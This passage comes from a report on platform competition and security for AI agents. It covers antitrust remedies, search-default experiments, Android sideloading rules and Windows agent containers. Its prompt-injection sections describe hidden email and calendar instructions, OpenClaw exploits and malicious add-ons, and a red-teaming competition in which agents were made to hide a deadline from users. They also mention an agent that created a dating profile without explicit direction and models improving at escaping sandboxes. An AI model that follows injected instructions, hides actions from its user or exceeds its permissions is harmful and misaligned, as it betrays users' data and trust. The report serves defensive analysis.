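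Mehta also extended the ban on exclusive deals to Google Assistant and the Gemini app, though the original case was about search. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* explains that Google may not, for example, require a phone maker to include Gemini as a condition of licensing Google's other apps. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment that December, Mehta wrote that Google must not be allowed to use its dominance in search to win the market for AI products.

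The judgment lasts six years and covers AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. A general assistant that also carries out tasks would qualify, but a specialised agent that only files expenses probably would not. The ban applies to contracts, so it does not stop Google from giving Gemini deeper access to Android than rivals get.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the finding that it broke the law. The government wants the court to uphold that finding and stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

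### Paying people to try Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to find out why people stay with Google. They recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. Of the 1,461 people in the final sample, 96% used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups and followed them for two months.

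| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share while they paid | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | No payment | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people to choose a default and showed them how to set it | No payment | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Paid $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | Paid $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 73% | 40% |

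Only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing when asked to choose a search engine. Most stayed because they believed Google was better, not because changing the setting took effort.

Of the people who were paid to switch to Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when the payments stopped. In the $10 group, people who accepted the offer had rated Google well ahead of Bing at the start, and two weeks with Bing closed about a third of that gap. When the researchers asked people why they had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. People could give both answers, so the experiment does not cleanly separate mistaken beliefs from habit. Allcott and colleagues found that either explanation led to nearly the same predictions about market shares.

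Two months after a two-day trial, the default change group still made 40% of its searches on Bing, compared with 22% in the group that had to make a choice. Some of these people had come to like Bing, but 42% of those who answered the exit survey said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much trouble. The researchers estimate that about a third of users never revisit a default. Defaults therefore keep inattentive users from switching, and they also keep attentive users from finding out that they might like something else.

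People's preferences varied widely. Paying them $1 moved 31% of searches to Bing for two weeks, and paying $25 moved 74%, so some people would not give up Google even for $25.

The researchers also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. These participants noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as nine points. Before the trial, Google users had expected Bing's results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

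The team then used a model based on the experiment to estimate the effects of different remedies in the US desktop market, where Bing's share is about 11%. A choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share by 1.3 points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but the average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. If Bing were the default for two weeks and users then had to choose, Google would lose 15 points and users would be no worse off.

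These estimates suggest that sharing Google's data with Bing, which is close to what Mehta required, would barely change market shares, though the researchers call this part of their work speculative. The estimates also suggest that a ban on payments would have cut Google's share far more, because Bing would probably have outbid smaller search engines for the default places. But part of that drop would have come from people being left with a search engine they didn't want.

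The experiment covered only computers, and switching may be harder on phones or in search bars built into the operating system. The participants take online surveys for money, so they may respond to $10 more readily than most people. The search logs came from Bing, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft's research arm, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

### Europe's Android case

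In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google a record €4.34 billion over similar contracts with companies that make and sell Android phones. Makers that wanted Google's app store had to preinstall Google Search and Chrome. Google paid some large makers and mobile operators not to preinstall rival search apps. It also barred makers that used its apps from selling any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.

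To show that preinstallation mattered, the Commission compared Android with Microsoft's phones, which came with Bing. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android phones went to Google, against less than 25% on Windows phones. Part of that difference must come from the buyers, since people who chose a Microsoft phone were probably already more open to Bing.

Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, which upheld most of it in September 2022 but overturned the finding about payments for exclusivity, which were central to the American case. The judges held that the Commission had not properly shown that these payments could shut out an equally efficient rival, and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In June 2025 an advocate general, who advises the court's judges, recommended rejecting the appeal.

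Google responded to the 2018 decision with choice screens. From April 2019, Android users in Europe saw a list of search apps the first time they opened Google Play after an update. They could install as many as they liked, but Google Search stayed on the phone. In 2020 Google began asking buyers of new Android phones to choose a default search engine during setup. Rival search engines had to bid for places on the list in quarterly auctions in each country. They objected because an auction favours whoever earns the most from each user, and Google made the places free in 2021.

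*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that the European measures reduced Google's market share by less than one percentage point. That fits the experiment, in which people who had never tried Bing did not pick it from a menu. Measures in Russia and Turkey cut Google's share by more than 10 points. The paper attributes the difference partly to how many users each measure reached and partly to local conditions. Europe's screen appeared only on new phones. Russia also had Yandex, a domestic search engine that people already knew, so a prompt offered many of them something they wanted.

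Browsers seem to be more like search in Russia. *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, discusses evidence from the choice screens that the Digital Markets Act requires on phones, where many people did not simply keep the browser that came with the device. Most people have probably used more than one browser, which makes it easier to choose.

### Installing apps from outside Google Play

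Android has always let people install apps from outside the Google Play store, a practice called sideloading. Epic Games relied on this in August 2018, when it released Fortnite for Android through its own website to avoid Google's 30% commission. A Google manager who discussed the launch with Epic wrote in her notes that the installation process was "frankly abysmal" and that most people would not go through its "15+ steps". She was trying to persuade Epic to use Google Play, so she had a reason to exaggerate. But in April 2020 Epic gave in and moved Fortnite to Google Play, complaining of "scary, repetitive security pop-ups" for sideloaded apps.

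Sideloading Fortnite also had real risks. Soon after the launch, Google found that another app on a Samsung phone could hijack Epic's installer and replace the game with malware. Epic fixed the flaw within about two days and accused Google of publicising it too soon.

Epic sued Google and Apple on the same day in August 2020. In December 2023 a San Francisco jury found that Google had illegally monopolised app distribution and in-app payments on Android, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025. The jury considered Google's installation warnings along with its payments to game developers and phone makers, so the verdict doesn't show how much the warnings alone mattered.

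The trial judge, James Donato, ordered Google to let rival app stores into Google Play. Google could still screen them for security, but it had to prove that its requirements were strictly necessary. In November 2025 Epic and Google proposed a settlement that addressed the warnings. It would let people install an approved app store from a website through a single screen with neutral wording.

### Identity checks for developers

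While Google was negotiating over warnings for app stores, it was preparing a new obstacle for individual apps. In August 2025, Google (2025) announced that apps on certified Android phones, which include nearly all Android phones sold outside China, would have to come from developers who had proved their identity to Google, even if those developers never use Google Play. The identity check does not examine the app itself.

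Google's stated reason is that anonymity lets criminals release a new malicious app as soon as Google blocks the old one. It says malware is 90 times more common among sideloaded apps than on Google Play, according to daily.dev's summary, *Android developer verification*. That ratio is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it doesn't show how much malware an identity check would stop. Some criminals will use stolen identities or pay other people to register, but the requirement would at least make each new attempt slower and more expensive.

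The strongest objections came from F-Droid, a long-running store for free and open-source Android apps. F-Droid builds many of its apps from code that volunteers publish, and it cannot make those volunteers register with Google. It also does not want to register the apps under its own name, because that would give it control over other people's work. It warned in September 2025 that the rule would end the project. Critics also object that Google would get a list of every Android developer and could cut any of them off, including those who deliberately avoid its store.

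Google relaxed its rules somewhat by adding an account for students and hobbyists, who can share an app with up to 20 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification. It also kept a way to install unregistered apps, which it calls the advanced flow. According to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the user has to switch on a setting in the developer options, unlock the phone, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart, wait 24 hours, and then return to the setting to allow these apps for seven days or indefinitely. People with a computer can instead install an app over a cable using a developer tool.

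The wait may be meant to counter a common scam in which a caller claims to be from the victim's bank and talks them through installing an app while they are panicking. A restart ends the call, and a day's delay gives the victim time to speak to someone else. An ordinary warning would help much less, because the caller can tell the victim to ignore it.

The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, starting with apps from seven participating stores. Google will begin a global rollout in January 2027 and extend it over several months to every source of apps. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations, so the burden falls mainly on projects like F-Droid. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can register their agents easily. A volunteer's modified version of an open-source agent is much more likely to face the 24-hour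 wait, although a pause may also be most useful for that kind of software.

### From search engines to agents

People will probably find it easier to judge agents than search engines. They may never notice that search results are in a slightly worse order, but they will notice if an agent books a meeting for the wrong Friday. A poor agent from an operating system owner should therefore lose users faster than a poor default search engine, provided they have tried something better. But users often can't tell why an agent failed. If a rival agent misses an appointment because the operating system has blocked it from the calendar, the user will probably blame the agent.

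Mistaken beliefs probably matter less for the largest rivals. Google users underestimated Bing because few of them had used it, whereas ChatGPT is better known than the agents that come with computers. The closest comparison for Copilot on Windows may be Bing in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. In the experiment's model, Google's share among Edge users is 22% and would rise to 34% if they all had to choose a search engine. The average Edge user would gain the equivalent of about $42 a year, and the average Chrome user 8 cents. A choice screen for agents on Windows could therefore help well-known rivals such as ChatGPT, and users who have Copilot only because it is the default, but it would do little for a small company with a little-known agent.

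A single default also matters less when people use several agents side by side, as they can on a computer. In the search engine experiment, by contrast, only 6.6% of participants did more than a tenth of their searches on an engine that wasn't their default.

Defaults are also more powerful for agents than for search engines in other ways. A search engine gives the same results whether or not it is the default, but Scott Morton reports that on Android only the default assistant can use the phone's central store of data from the user's apps. Being the default therefore affects both how well an agent works and how easy it is to open. The EU's July 2026 order aims to end that arrangement. Switching agents is also harder. The researchers found that changing search engines took negligible effort, but someone who changes agents may have to connect their mail and calendar again, approve a series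 of permissions, and teach the new agent their preferences.

These differences affect when an operating system should ask people to choose. In the experiment, a prompt had little effect on people who had never used the alternative, and a much larger effect after a two-week trial. The same approach could work for agents, but trying an agent is riskier than trying Bing, because people have to let it read their mail to judge whether it can handle it.

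## What has gone wrong with agents that have deep access

An agent that reads a user's email also reads messages from strangers. A message that looks like a newsletter could include an instruction telling the agent to forward the user's latest invoices. A mail program would only display that text, but an agent might follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, is the main reason it is riskier to give deep access to an agent than to an ordinary program.

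### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

A language model reads the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as a single stream of text, and uses all of it to choose its next step. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give more weight to the user's words than to an email's. Training makes the model likely to follow the markers but doesn't guarantee that it will, and an attacker can fake them.

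Databases used to have a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms that asked for a name or address, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database would not run data as commands, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

An agent can't ignore every request it reads. When a colleague emails asking to move Thursday's meeting, the user wants the agent to act on it. Whether the agent should also act on "please send me last week's notes" depends on who is asking and whether the user would approve, which a filter for suspicious wording can't determine.

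How much harm an attack can do depends on whether the agent has private data, is exposed to outside content, and can act or send data. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Strangers can't influence an agent that reads only the user's own files. If an agent reads strangers' mail but can't send anything, it might mislead its user, but it can't leak the user's secrets. The agent in the meeting example needs all three capabilities to do its job. Screen automation usually provides them together, since the display shows both private and outside content and the agent can click Send.

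### OpenClaw

In 2026 many people gave an agent called OpenClaw all three on their own computers, with no gatekeeper involved. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released it under an earlier name in November 2025. It is free and open-source, takes instructions through messaging apps, and relies on a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that it can run commands, read and write files, and manage mail and calendars. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) adds web browsing, shopping and screenshots, and reports that more than 85,000 people bookmarked the code on the developer site GitHub in about a week.

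Attackers could exploit the best-known flaw just by getting a user to visit a malicious web page. The page could steal the token that proved the user's identity to OpenClaw, switch off the safety controls and run commands on the computer. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that this worked even on installations that could not be reached from the internet, because the victim's browser made the connection. OpenClaw released a fix on 29 January 2026, a few days before the flaw became public, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks. Researchers soon found the fix incomplete, according to SecurityWeek.

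Many more reports followed. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. One recurring mistake was to decide who could give the agent orders by checking messaging account details that people can change. OpenClaw gives a total of 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which it closed 746 as invalid and published 535. It accepted only 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical. These figures may flatter OpenClaw, because it was judging reports about its own product. However, the number of reports also depends heavily on how many people are looking for flaws, and an unusual number were looking at OpenClaw.

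OpenClaw's gateway, the component that receives its instructions, should normally accept connections only from the same computer. But eSecurity Planet reported that the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 installations open to the public internet on 31 January. *ASTELD* (2026) cites live checks from late March that found about 500,000, of which more than 15,000 were directly exploitable through known flaws. The 15,000 figure is more useful because attackers cannot necessarily get into every installation they can find. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to misconfigured software, cloud deployment and users' own choices. Microsoft and Apple could not have protected installations on rented servers, but stricter defaults in Windows or macOS might have protected some of the others.

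### Malicious add-ons

Criminals attacked OpenClaw's users, mainly through ClawHub, a public marketplace for add-ons that teach the agent new tasks. Publishing there required a single text file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Attackers gave their add-ons names like those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. The add-ons stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for paid AI services.

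Counts of malicious add-ons vary with the date and the method. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that the security company Koi checked 2,857 add-ons and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, a total it later raised to 824 as the marketplace grew. By 5 February Antiy, a Chinese security company, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a more careful count of the 66,157 add-ons available on 20 April. A scan picked out 2,473 suspects, and the researchers ran tests and reviewed the evidence by hand to confirm 627 as malicious, just under 1% of the marketplace. By 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable there.

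The marketplace was cleaner by then, but attackers had adapted. In August TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity had found attackers cloning add-ons and inserting malicious code only later. One family of these add-ons had 1.7 million downloads, though that overstates the number of victims if many of the downloads came before the malicious update.

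Most of these attacks did not depend on anything new about AI. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious add-ons and found that 607 used the same trick of requiring the user or agent to install a fake "prerequisite" first. The payloads were ordinary malware, often designed to steal passwords. Store reviewers can catch this sort of fraud, so these attacks are a reason for some gatekeeping, but a weaker reason to limit what an honest agent may do.

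An agent can also cause trouble without any attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, connected his OpenClaw agent to services for agents to explore what it could do. He later found that, without his explicit direction, it had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches.

### What OpenClaw's makers changed

OpenClaw fixed flaws in its authentication and sandbox, moved functions out of the core program into plugins, and stopped leaving passwords in the agent's prompts and logs. Steinberger, who joined OpenAI in February 2026, now works on releases with a second person, and OpenAI also supports the project. Stricter screening also creates problems for honest developers. In one month the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of them appeals from add-on authors whose work the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged.

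In September the security company Trail of Bits finished an audit of OpenClaw that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had fixed every flaw that needed action. One lesson was that an agent partway through a long task must lose access as soon as the user revokes a permission.

According to The Register, OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, still left its sandbox off by default and stored passwords and keys unencrypted. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that in earlier tests of a variant called QClaw, 113 of 205 attacks succeeded, including 12 of 14 attempts to get at passwords and keys.

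OpenClaw defends its design by saying that each agent is meant for one trusted person, and that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust gives those people its powers. Steinberger made this point about a February study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He complained that the researchers had disabled the guardrails and then presented the failures as normal behaviour. His complaint seems fair, but limiting each agent to one trusted person does not solve prompt injection. An agent that reads its owner's mail takes in text from anyone who has the address, so the owner is unintentionally sharing the agent with strangers.

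### How often prompt injection works

The best measurements come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

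In each of the 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled one piece of content that the agent would read while doing it. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker wrote the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker had to make the assistant mark an important deadline reminder as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it.

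Attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%), and at least once against every model. In eight scenarios, the agents worked through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and the hostile text appeared in places such as adverts and sidebars. The researchers also ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models in the competition and two others.

| Model | Maker | Success rate, all attempts | Success rate, controlling a computer | Success rate, rerun of successful attacks |
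|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% | 16.2% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Not entered | Not entered | 16% |
| All models in the competition | | 3.2% | 3.1% | |

These rates overstate the danger of any single attempt. Attackers in the competition could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, unlike a stranger sending an email. But a stranger can send many emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. Successes in the competition did accumulate at a fairly steady rate, even against the strongest models.

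Newer models have replaced all of those in the table and may resist attacks better, as Gemini 3 Pro did compared with its predecessor. But the competition gives little reason to think that greater ability alone makes a model safer. Dziemian and colleagues found that the link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack was weak enough to be chance. How the developer trained the model seemed to matter more. One attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness.

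The researchers therefore recommend limits outside the model, for example on what an agent can do once it has read outside content. Operating system owners have a good argument for setting such limits themselves, because a limit in the operating system still holds after an attacker has fooled the model. The owner can also build it, as Microsoft is doing with containers for agents on Windows.

### Advice from governments

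On 1 May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk tasks for now.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In their example, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, inherits all of that access and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Design and configuration risks include checking a permission once at start-up and never again. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way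 nobody wanted, such as turning off security updates to avoid restarting a machine. Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools, so that one failure or one fake tool affects the rest. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to work out afterwards which part of the system made a decision.

Most of the remedies are familiar from ordinary computer security. An agent should have the least access its task requires, for the shortest possible time, and should use only approved tools. A person should approve actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies treat filters against prompt injection as a partial defence.

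On a home computer, this advice would rule out much of what people do with OpenClaw. It might even rule out letting an agent answer mail unsupervised, since mail is often sensitive. But the agencies were writing for governments and companies, and they still encourage adoption. In a follow-up that July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again urged organisations to keep exploring AI while warning about combining autonomy, tools and privileges.

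### Are owners' own agents safer?

All this evidence supports the claim that deep access is dangerous. But an owner that refuses access to rivals while keeping it for its own agent also needs to show that rivals are more dangerous than the owner. The agencies' advice is based on what an agent can reach and do, so it applies to Copilot and Gemini as much as to OpenClaw.

Microsoft's agents have had serious flaws of the same kind. *Reprompt*, by the security company Varonis, describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot in which one click on a genuine Microsoft link let an attacker extract the user's personal data. The attack continued after the user closed the chat, according to BeyondMachines. Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026. In June 2025, another company, Aim Security, disclosed a flaw in Copilot for businesses that let an email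 with hidden instructions make Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected.

In August 2025 the researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that hidden text in a calendar invitation could take over Google's Gemini when the user asked about the week's events. They used it to switch off lights and open shutters in a flat. The attack was possible because Google had designed Gemini to have access to both the calendar and the home controls. Google added defences and said that criminals had not used the technique.

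Researchers found these flaws in Copilot and Gemini before any known criminal use, whereas criminals stole from OpenClaw's users through hundreds of add-ons. The owners' better record here has more to do with OpenClaw's unvetted marketplace than with who owns the operating system. Large rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their agents' models centrally and can fix many flaws for everyone at once, as Microsoft can. OpenClaw's users had to update their own copies, and thousands of installations were still open to known attacks in late March, which suggests that many users did not.

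The competition suggests the opposite, since Google's model did worst and Anthropic's did best. That comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic and OpenAI helped design the scenarios and Google did not. Participants saw the models under random names, though, which limits any bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with its reasoning mode on, while most of the others did not, and products add filters and confirmation screens that the competition left out. The comparison hardly applies to Microsoft. Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models, so Microsoft's agent and a rival's may share weaknesses.

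Microsoft's conduct towards OpenClaw suggests it thought the risk was manageable. In February 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus, but by May Microsoft was testing a desktop product built on it.

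## AI agents on Windows

Microsoft could not easily keep an agent like OpenClaw off Windows, because a desktop program gets most of the access an agent needs as soon as the user starts it. Since 2025 the company has been building a more controlled way for agents to get access, and rival agents can use both routes for now. The effect on competition depends on whether Microsoft restricts the desktop route, and whether Copilot then has to follow the same rules as rival agents.

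### What an ordinary program can do

An ordinary Windows program still has broad access to the computer. Windows does not normally ask the user before the program opens their files, and the program can also take screenshots and start automatically each time the user signs in.

Instead of using screenshots, an agent can work through UI Automation, a Windows accessibility interface that Microsoft built for screen readers and similar tools. Through it, a program presents its window as a tree of labelled parts, such as buttons and text boxes, and accepts commands for them. To answer the email about Friday's meeting, an agent can read the colleague's message as exact text, put its answer directly into the message box, and trigger the "Reply" button without moving the mouse. This depends on how well the developer has labelled the parts. Many games and some older programs draw their own buttons,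 so the agent finds a single part with no buttons listed inside it and has to go back to screenshots.

Since Vista, Windows has given each running program an integrity level and blocked it from sending clicks or keystrokes to programs at a higher level. Most programs run at medium, and those the user starts as an administrator run at high, so an agent running at medium can operate the mail program but not a system tool running as administrator. When a program requests administrator rights, Windows normally shows the request on a separate desktop that ordinary programs can't see or click, so an agent misdirected by a hostile email can't approve its own request.

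As an exception, an accessibility tool can ask to operate windows at higher levels if it has a trusted signature and is in a protected folder. Users can also run an agent as administrator, which removes most of these limits.

A rival agent can move a meeting without those higher rights, so it depends on the operating system owner's permission much less on Windows today than it would on a phone. Malware benefits from the same freedom, which gives Microsoft a legitimate reason to restrict it.

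### Connectors, workspace and taskbar

In November 2025, Microsoft previewed agent connectors, which add structured integration to this older kind of access. In Microsoft's example, Manus, a general-purpose agent from another company, uses the File Explorer connector to build a website from documents on the user's PC. The user approves the access and doesn't have to upload the files by hand.

The agent workspace, previewed at the same time, lets an agent operate programs in a contained environment, under its own identity, while the user keeps working. Without it, an agent that controls the mouse gets in the user's way. Microsoft's Copilot Actions was the first agent to use the workspace. In the early preview, the feature was off until an administrator turned it on, and agents needed the user's consent to access personal folders such as Documents.

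Microsoft also began putting agents on the taskbar. A user can type "@" in a box called Ask Copilot, choose an agent, and watch its progress through an icon. The choice includes other companies' agents if the user's employer makes them available. This gives rivals a real opportunity to reach Windows users, though through a Copilot-branded box.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft released an early version of Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, which let developers restrict a whole agent or only the code it writes. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's October announcement, uses the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent must be able to change the site's files and read the live server's settings, but it might also change those settings as a shortcut and break the site. With a container, the developer lists the files and network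 destinations the agent may use, and the agent cannot edit the list. The container is meant to block access to everything else.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two kinds of container. Process isolation restricts one program inside the user's own session. It adds little delay, so it suits coding agents that run many small pieces of code. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows session and account, isolated from the user's screen, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. Windows records the session's activity under the agent's identity, so an administrator can tell whether the employee or the agent deleted a file.

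Session isolation seems better suited to an agent that works through the screen, but Microsoft said the first release would support only non-interactive sessions. The early containers were therefore more useful for coding agents than for an agent that operates a calendar by clicking.

Microsoft also warned in the early version's documentation that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", and said that some policies were known to allow too much. On Windows, developers could not yet block specific folders or filter network traffic by destination. In June, Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS for AI* (2026) reported the warning alongside Microsoft's talk of making agents trustworthy in production.

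Microsoft promised to fix the permissive policies before a wider release, and on 7 October 2026 it declared the containers generally available. The announcement came at a Windows event in San Francisco, where Nadella presented Windows as a box for AI agents, according to *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026). Four months is a short time for outside researchers to test a new boundary. Microsoft has cited research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and it plans a stronger option that runs each agent in a small virtual machine.

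In June, Microsoft named its rivals OpenAI, Manus and OpenClaw among its partners. Its own GitHub Copilot had already adopted process isolation by then. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that by October the agents supporting the containers included OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and Replit, and that Manus, Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude Code were expected to follow. The containers' code is open source and also runs on macOS and Linux, so adopting it does not tie an agent to Windows.

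Containers only partly solve prompt injection. If a container lets an agent reach only the calendar and the mail server, a hostile email could not make the agent read the user's tax returns from disk. But it could still make the agent email last week's notes to a stranger. That message would go through the same mail server as a reply to a colleague, so a list of permitted destinations would allow both. Stopping the message to the stranger requires checking the recipient or asking the user.

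Using the containers is also voluntary. Developers can still release agents that run with the user's full authority, and malware authors certainly will. For now, the containers help careful developers but give Microsoft no power to exclude anyone. That would change if Windows or a customer's IT department began to require them.

### Agent 365 and company administrators

IT departments can already track and control their organisation's agents with Microsoft's Agent 365 service. According to Microsoft (2026), organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since the service launched in May 2026. At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft announced that agents from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others would get their own identities in Entra, its system for managing accounts. The feature is a preview, and Microsoft expected to finish adding the first group of platforms in December.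 Separate identities let a security team cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the employee who uses it.

At the same conference, Microsoft (2026) previewed a feature that lets administrators list agents they have not approved. A PC running a listed agent fails its compliance check, and the company's systems block it from work data until the employee removes the agent. A second set of policies lets administrators decide which files and networks an approved agent can reach from inside its container.

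Customers, not Microsoft, make these decisions, and many companies want this control after the OpenClaw incidents. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026), a specialist in Microsoft's management tools, likes the approach because it extends checks that administrators already use. He also notes that Microsoft has not explained how its software finds agents or what counts as one. Those definitions could affect competition. If the tools can restrict well-known agents in detail but can only allow or block the rest, a cautious administrator will tend to block the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic should do well under such a system, but customers may never try a small company's agent.

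The parts of the system are at very different stages:

| Feature | What it does | Open to rivals | Latest announced stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent connectors | Link agents to files and programs | Yes | Preview, November 2025 |
| Agent workspace | Gives an agent a contained place to work | Yes | Preview, November 2025 |
| Agents on the taskbar | Start and monitor agents | Yes, if the employer allows them | Preview, November 2025 |
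| Execution Containers | Restrict files and network access | Yes | General release, October 2026 |
| Entra identities for other companies' agents | Separate an agent's actions from a person's | Yes, on supported platforms | Preview, November 2026 |
| Blocking of unapproved agents | Keeps PCs that run them away from work data | Not applicable | Preview, November 2026 |
| Signed programs by default | Stops unsigned software unless the user overrides | Applies to all software | Plan, February 2026 |

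### The plan for signed programs and permission prompts

The last row could affect far more people than the others. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026) describes two changes. Windows would by default run only properly signed programs, services and drivers. It would also ask the user, as a phone does, before a program could access sensitive resources such as files, the camera or the microphone, or install other unintended software.

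Windows already has some of these protections, but Windows Latest's *Windows to allow only signed apps and drivers to run by default* (2026) explains that most are off by default, limited to some devices, or active only after a clean installation. Users and administrators would be able to override the signing rule for particular programs, and users could withdraw a permission later. Microsoft promised to first show people what their programs do and to give developers time to adapt, but it set no date for the full change.

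The signing rule was mostly absent from Ignite nine months later. Microsoft previewed Windows baseline protection, which *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) describes as grouping existing defences, such as checks on start-up code, into one state that a company can verify. The name resembles February's "Baseline Security Mode", but verifying that a PC's defences are on does not block unsigned programs. At the same event, Microsoft made its interfaces for running security products outside the kernel generally available.

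The February plan would probably protect users from much of what went wrong with OpenClaw. Most of the malicious add-ons contained instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite, and a rule against unsigned software would block many such downloads. A prompt might also alert someone whose new weather program tried to read their documents. But a signature shows only who published a program and that nobody has altered it since, so it has the same weakness as Google's identity checks on Android developers. The rule may also miss agents that consist of scripts. OpenClaw runs inside Node.js, a signed program used by many developers, so Windows would have to check the scripts too.

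Agents have plausible reasons to request nearly every permission, so users will get used to approving the prompts. The prompts also don't protect users from a hostile email that arrives after they have agreed.

The same plan could also make it harder for some agents to reach users. A volunteer who maintains an open-source agent might have to pay for a certificate or lose users who are afraid of the override. Microsoft has not described the override in detail, so it is unclear whether it will be as slow as Google's version for Android, which involves a restart and a 24-hour wait. Even a company with a certificate could lose users if its agent needed separate approval for files, the microphone and the screen while Copilot worked immediately.

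OpenAI does not seem worried about Microsoft's plan. Ari Weinstein, a member of its product staff, welcomed the plan in Microsoft's announcement, as did CrowdStrike and Raycast, which makes a productivity tool. These endorsements are weak evidence, because Microsoft chose them and all three companies need Microsoft's cooperation.

### Whether Copilot faces fewer prompts

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many permission prompts Copilot and a rival show for the same task on the same PC, and most of the new prompts do not exist yet. The February announcement covers "apps and AI agents" but does not specify whether these include Microsoft's own.

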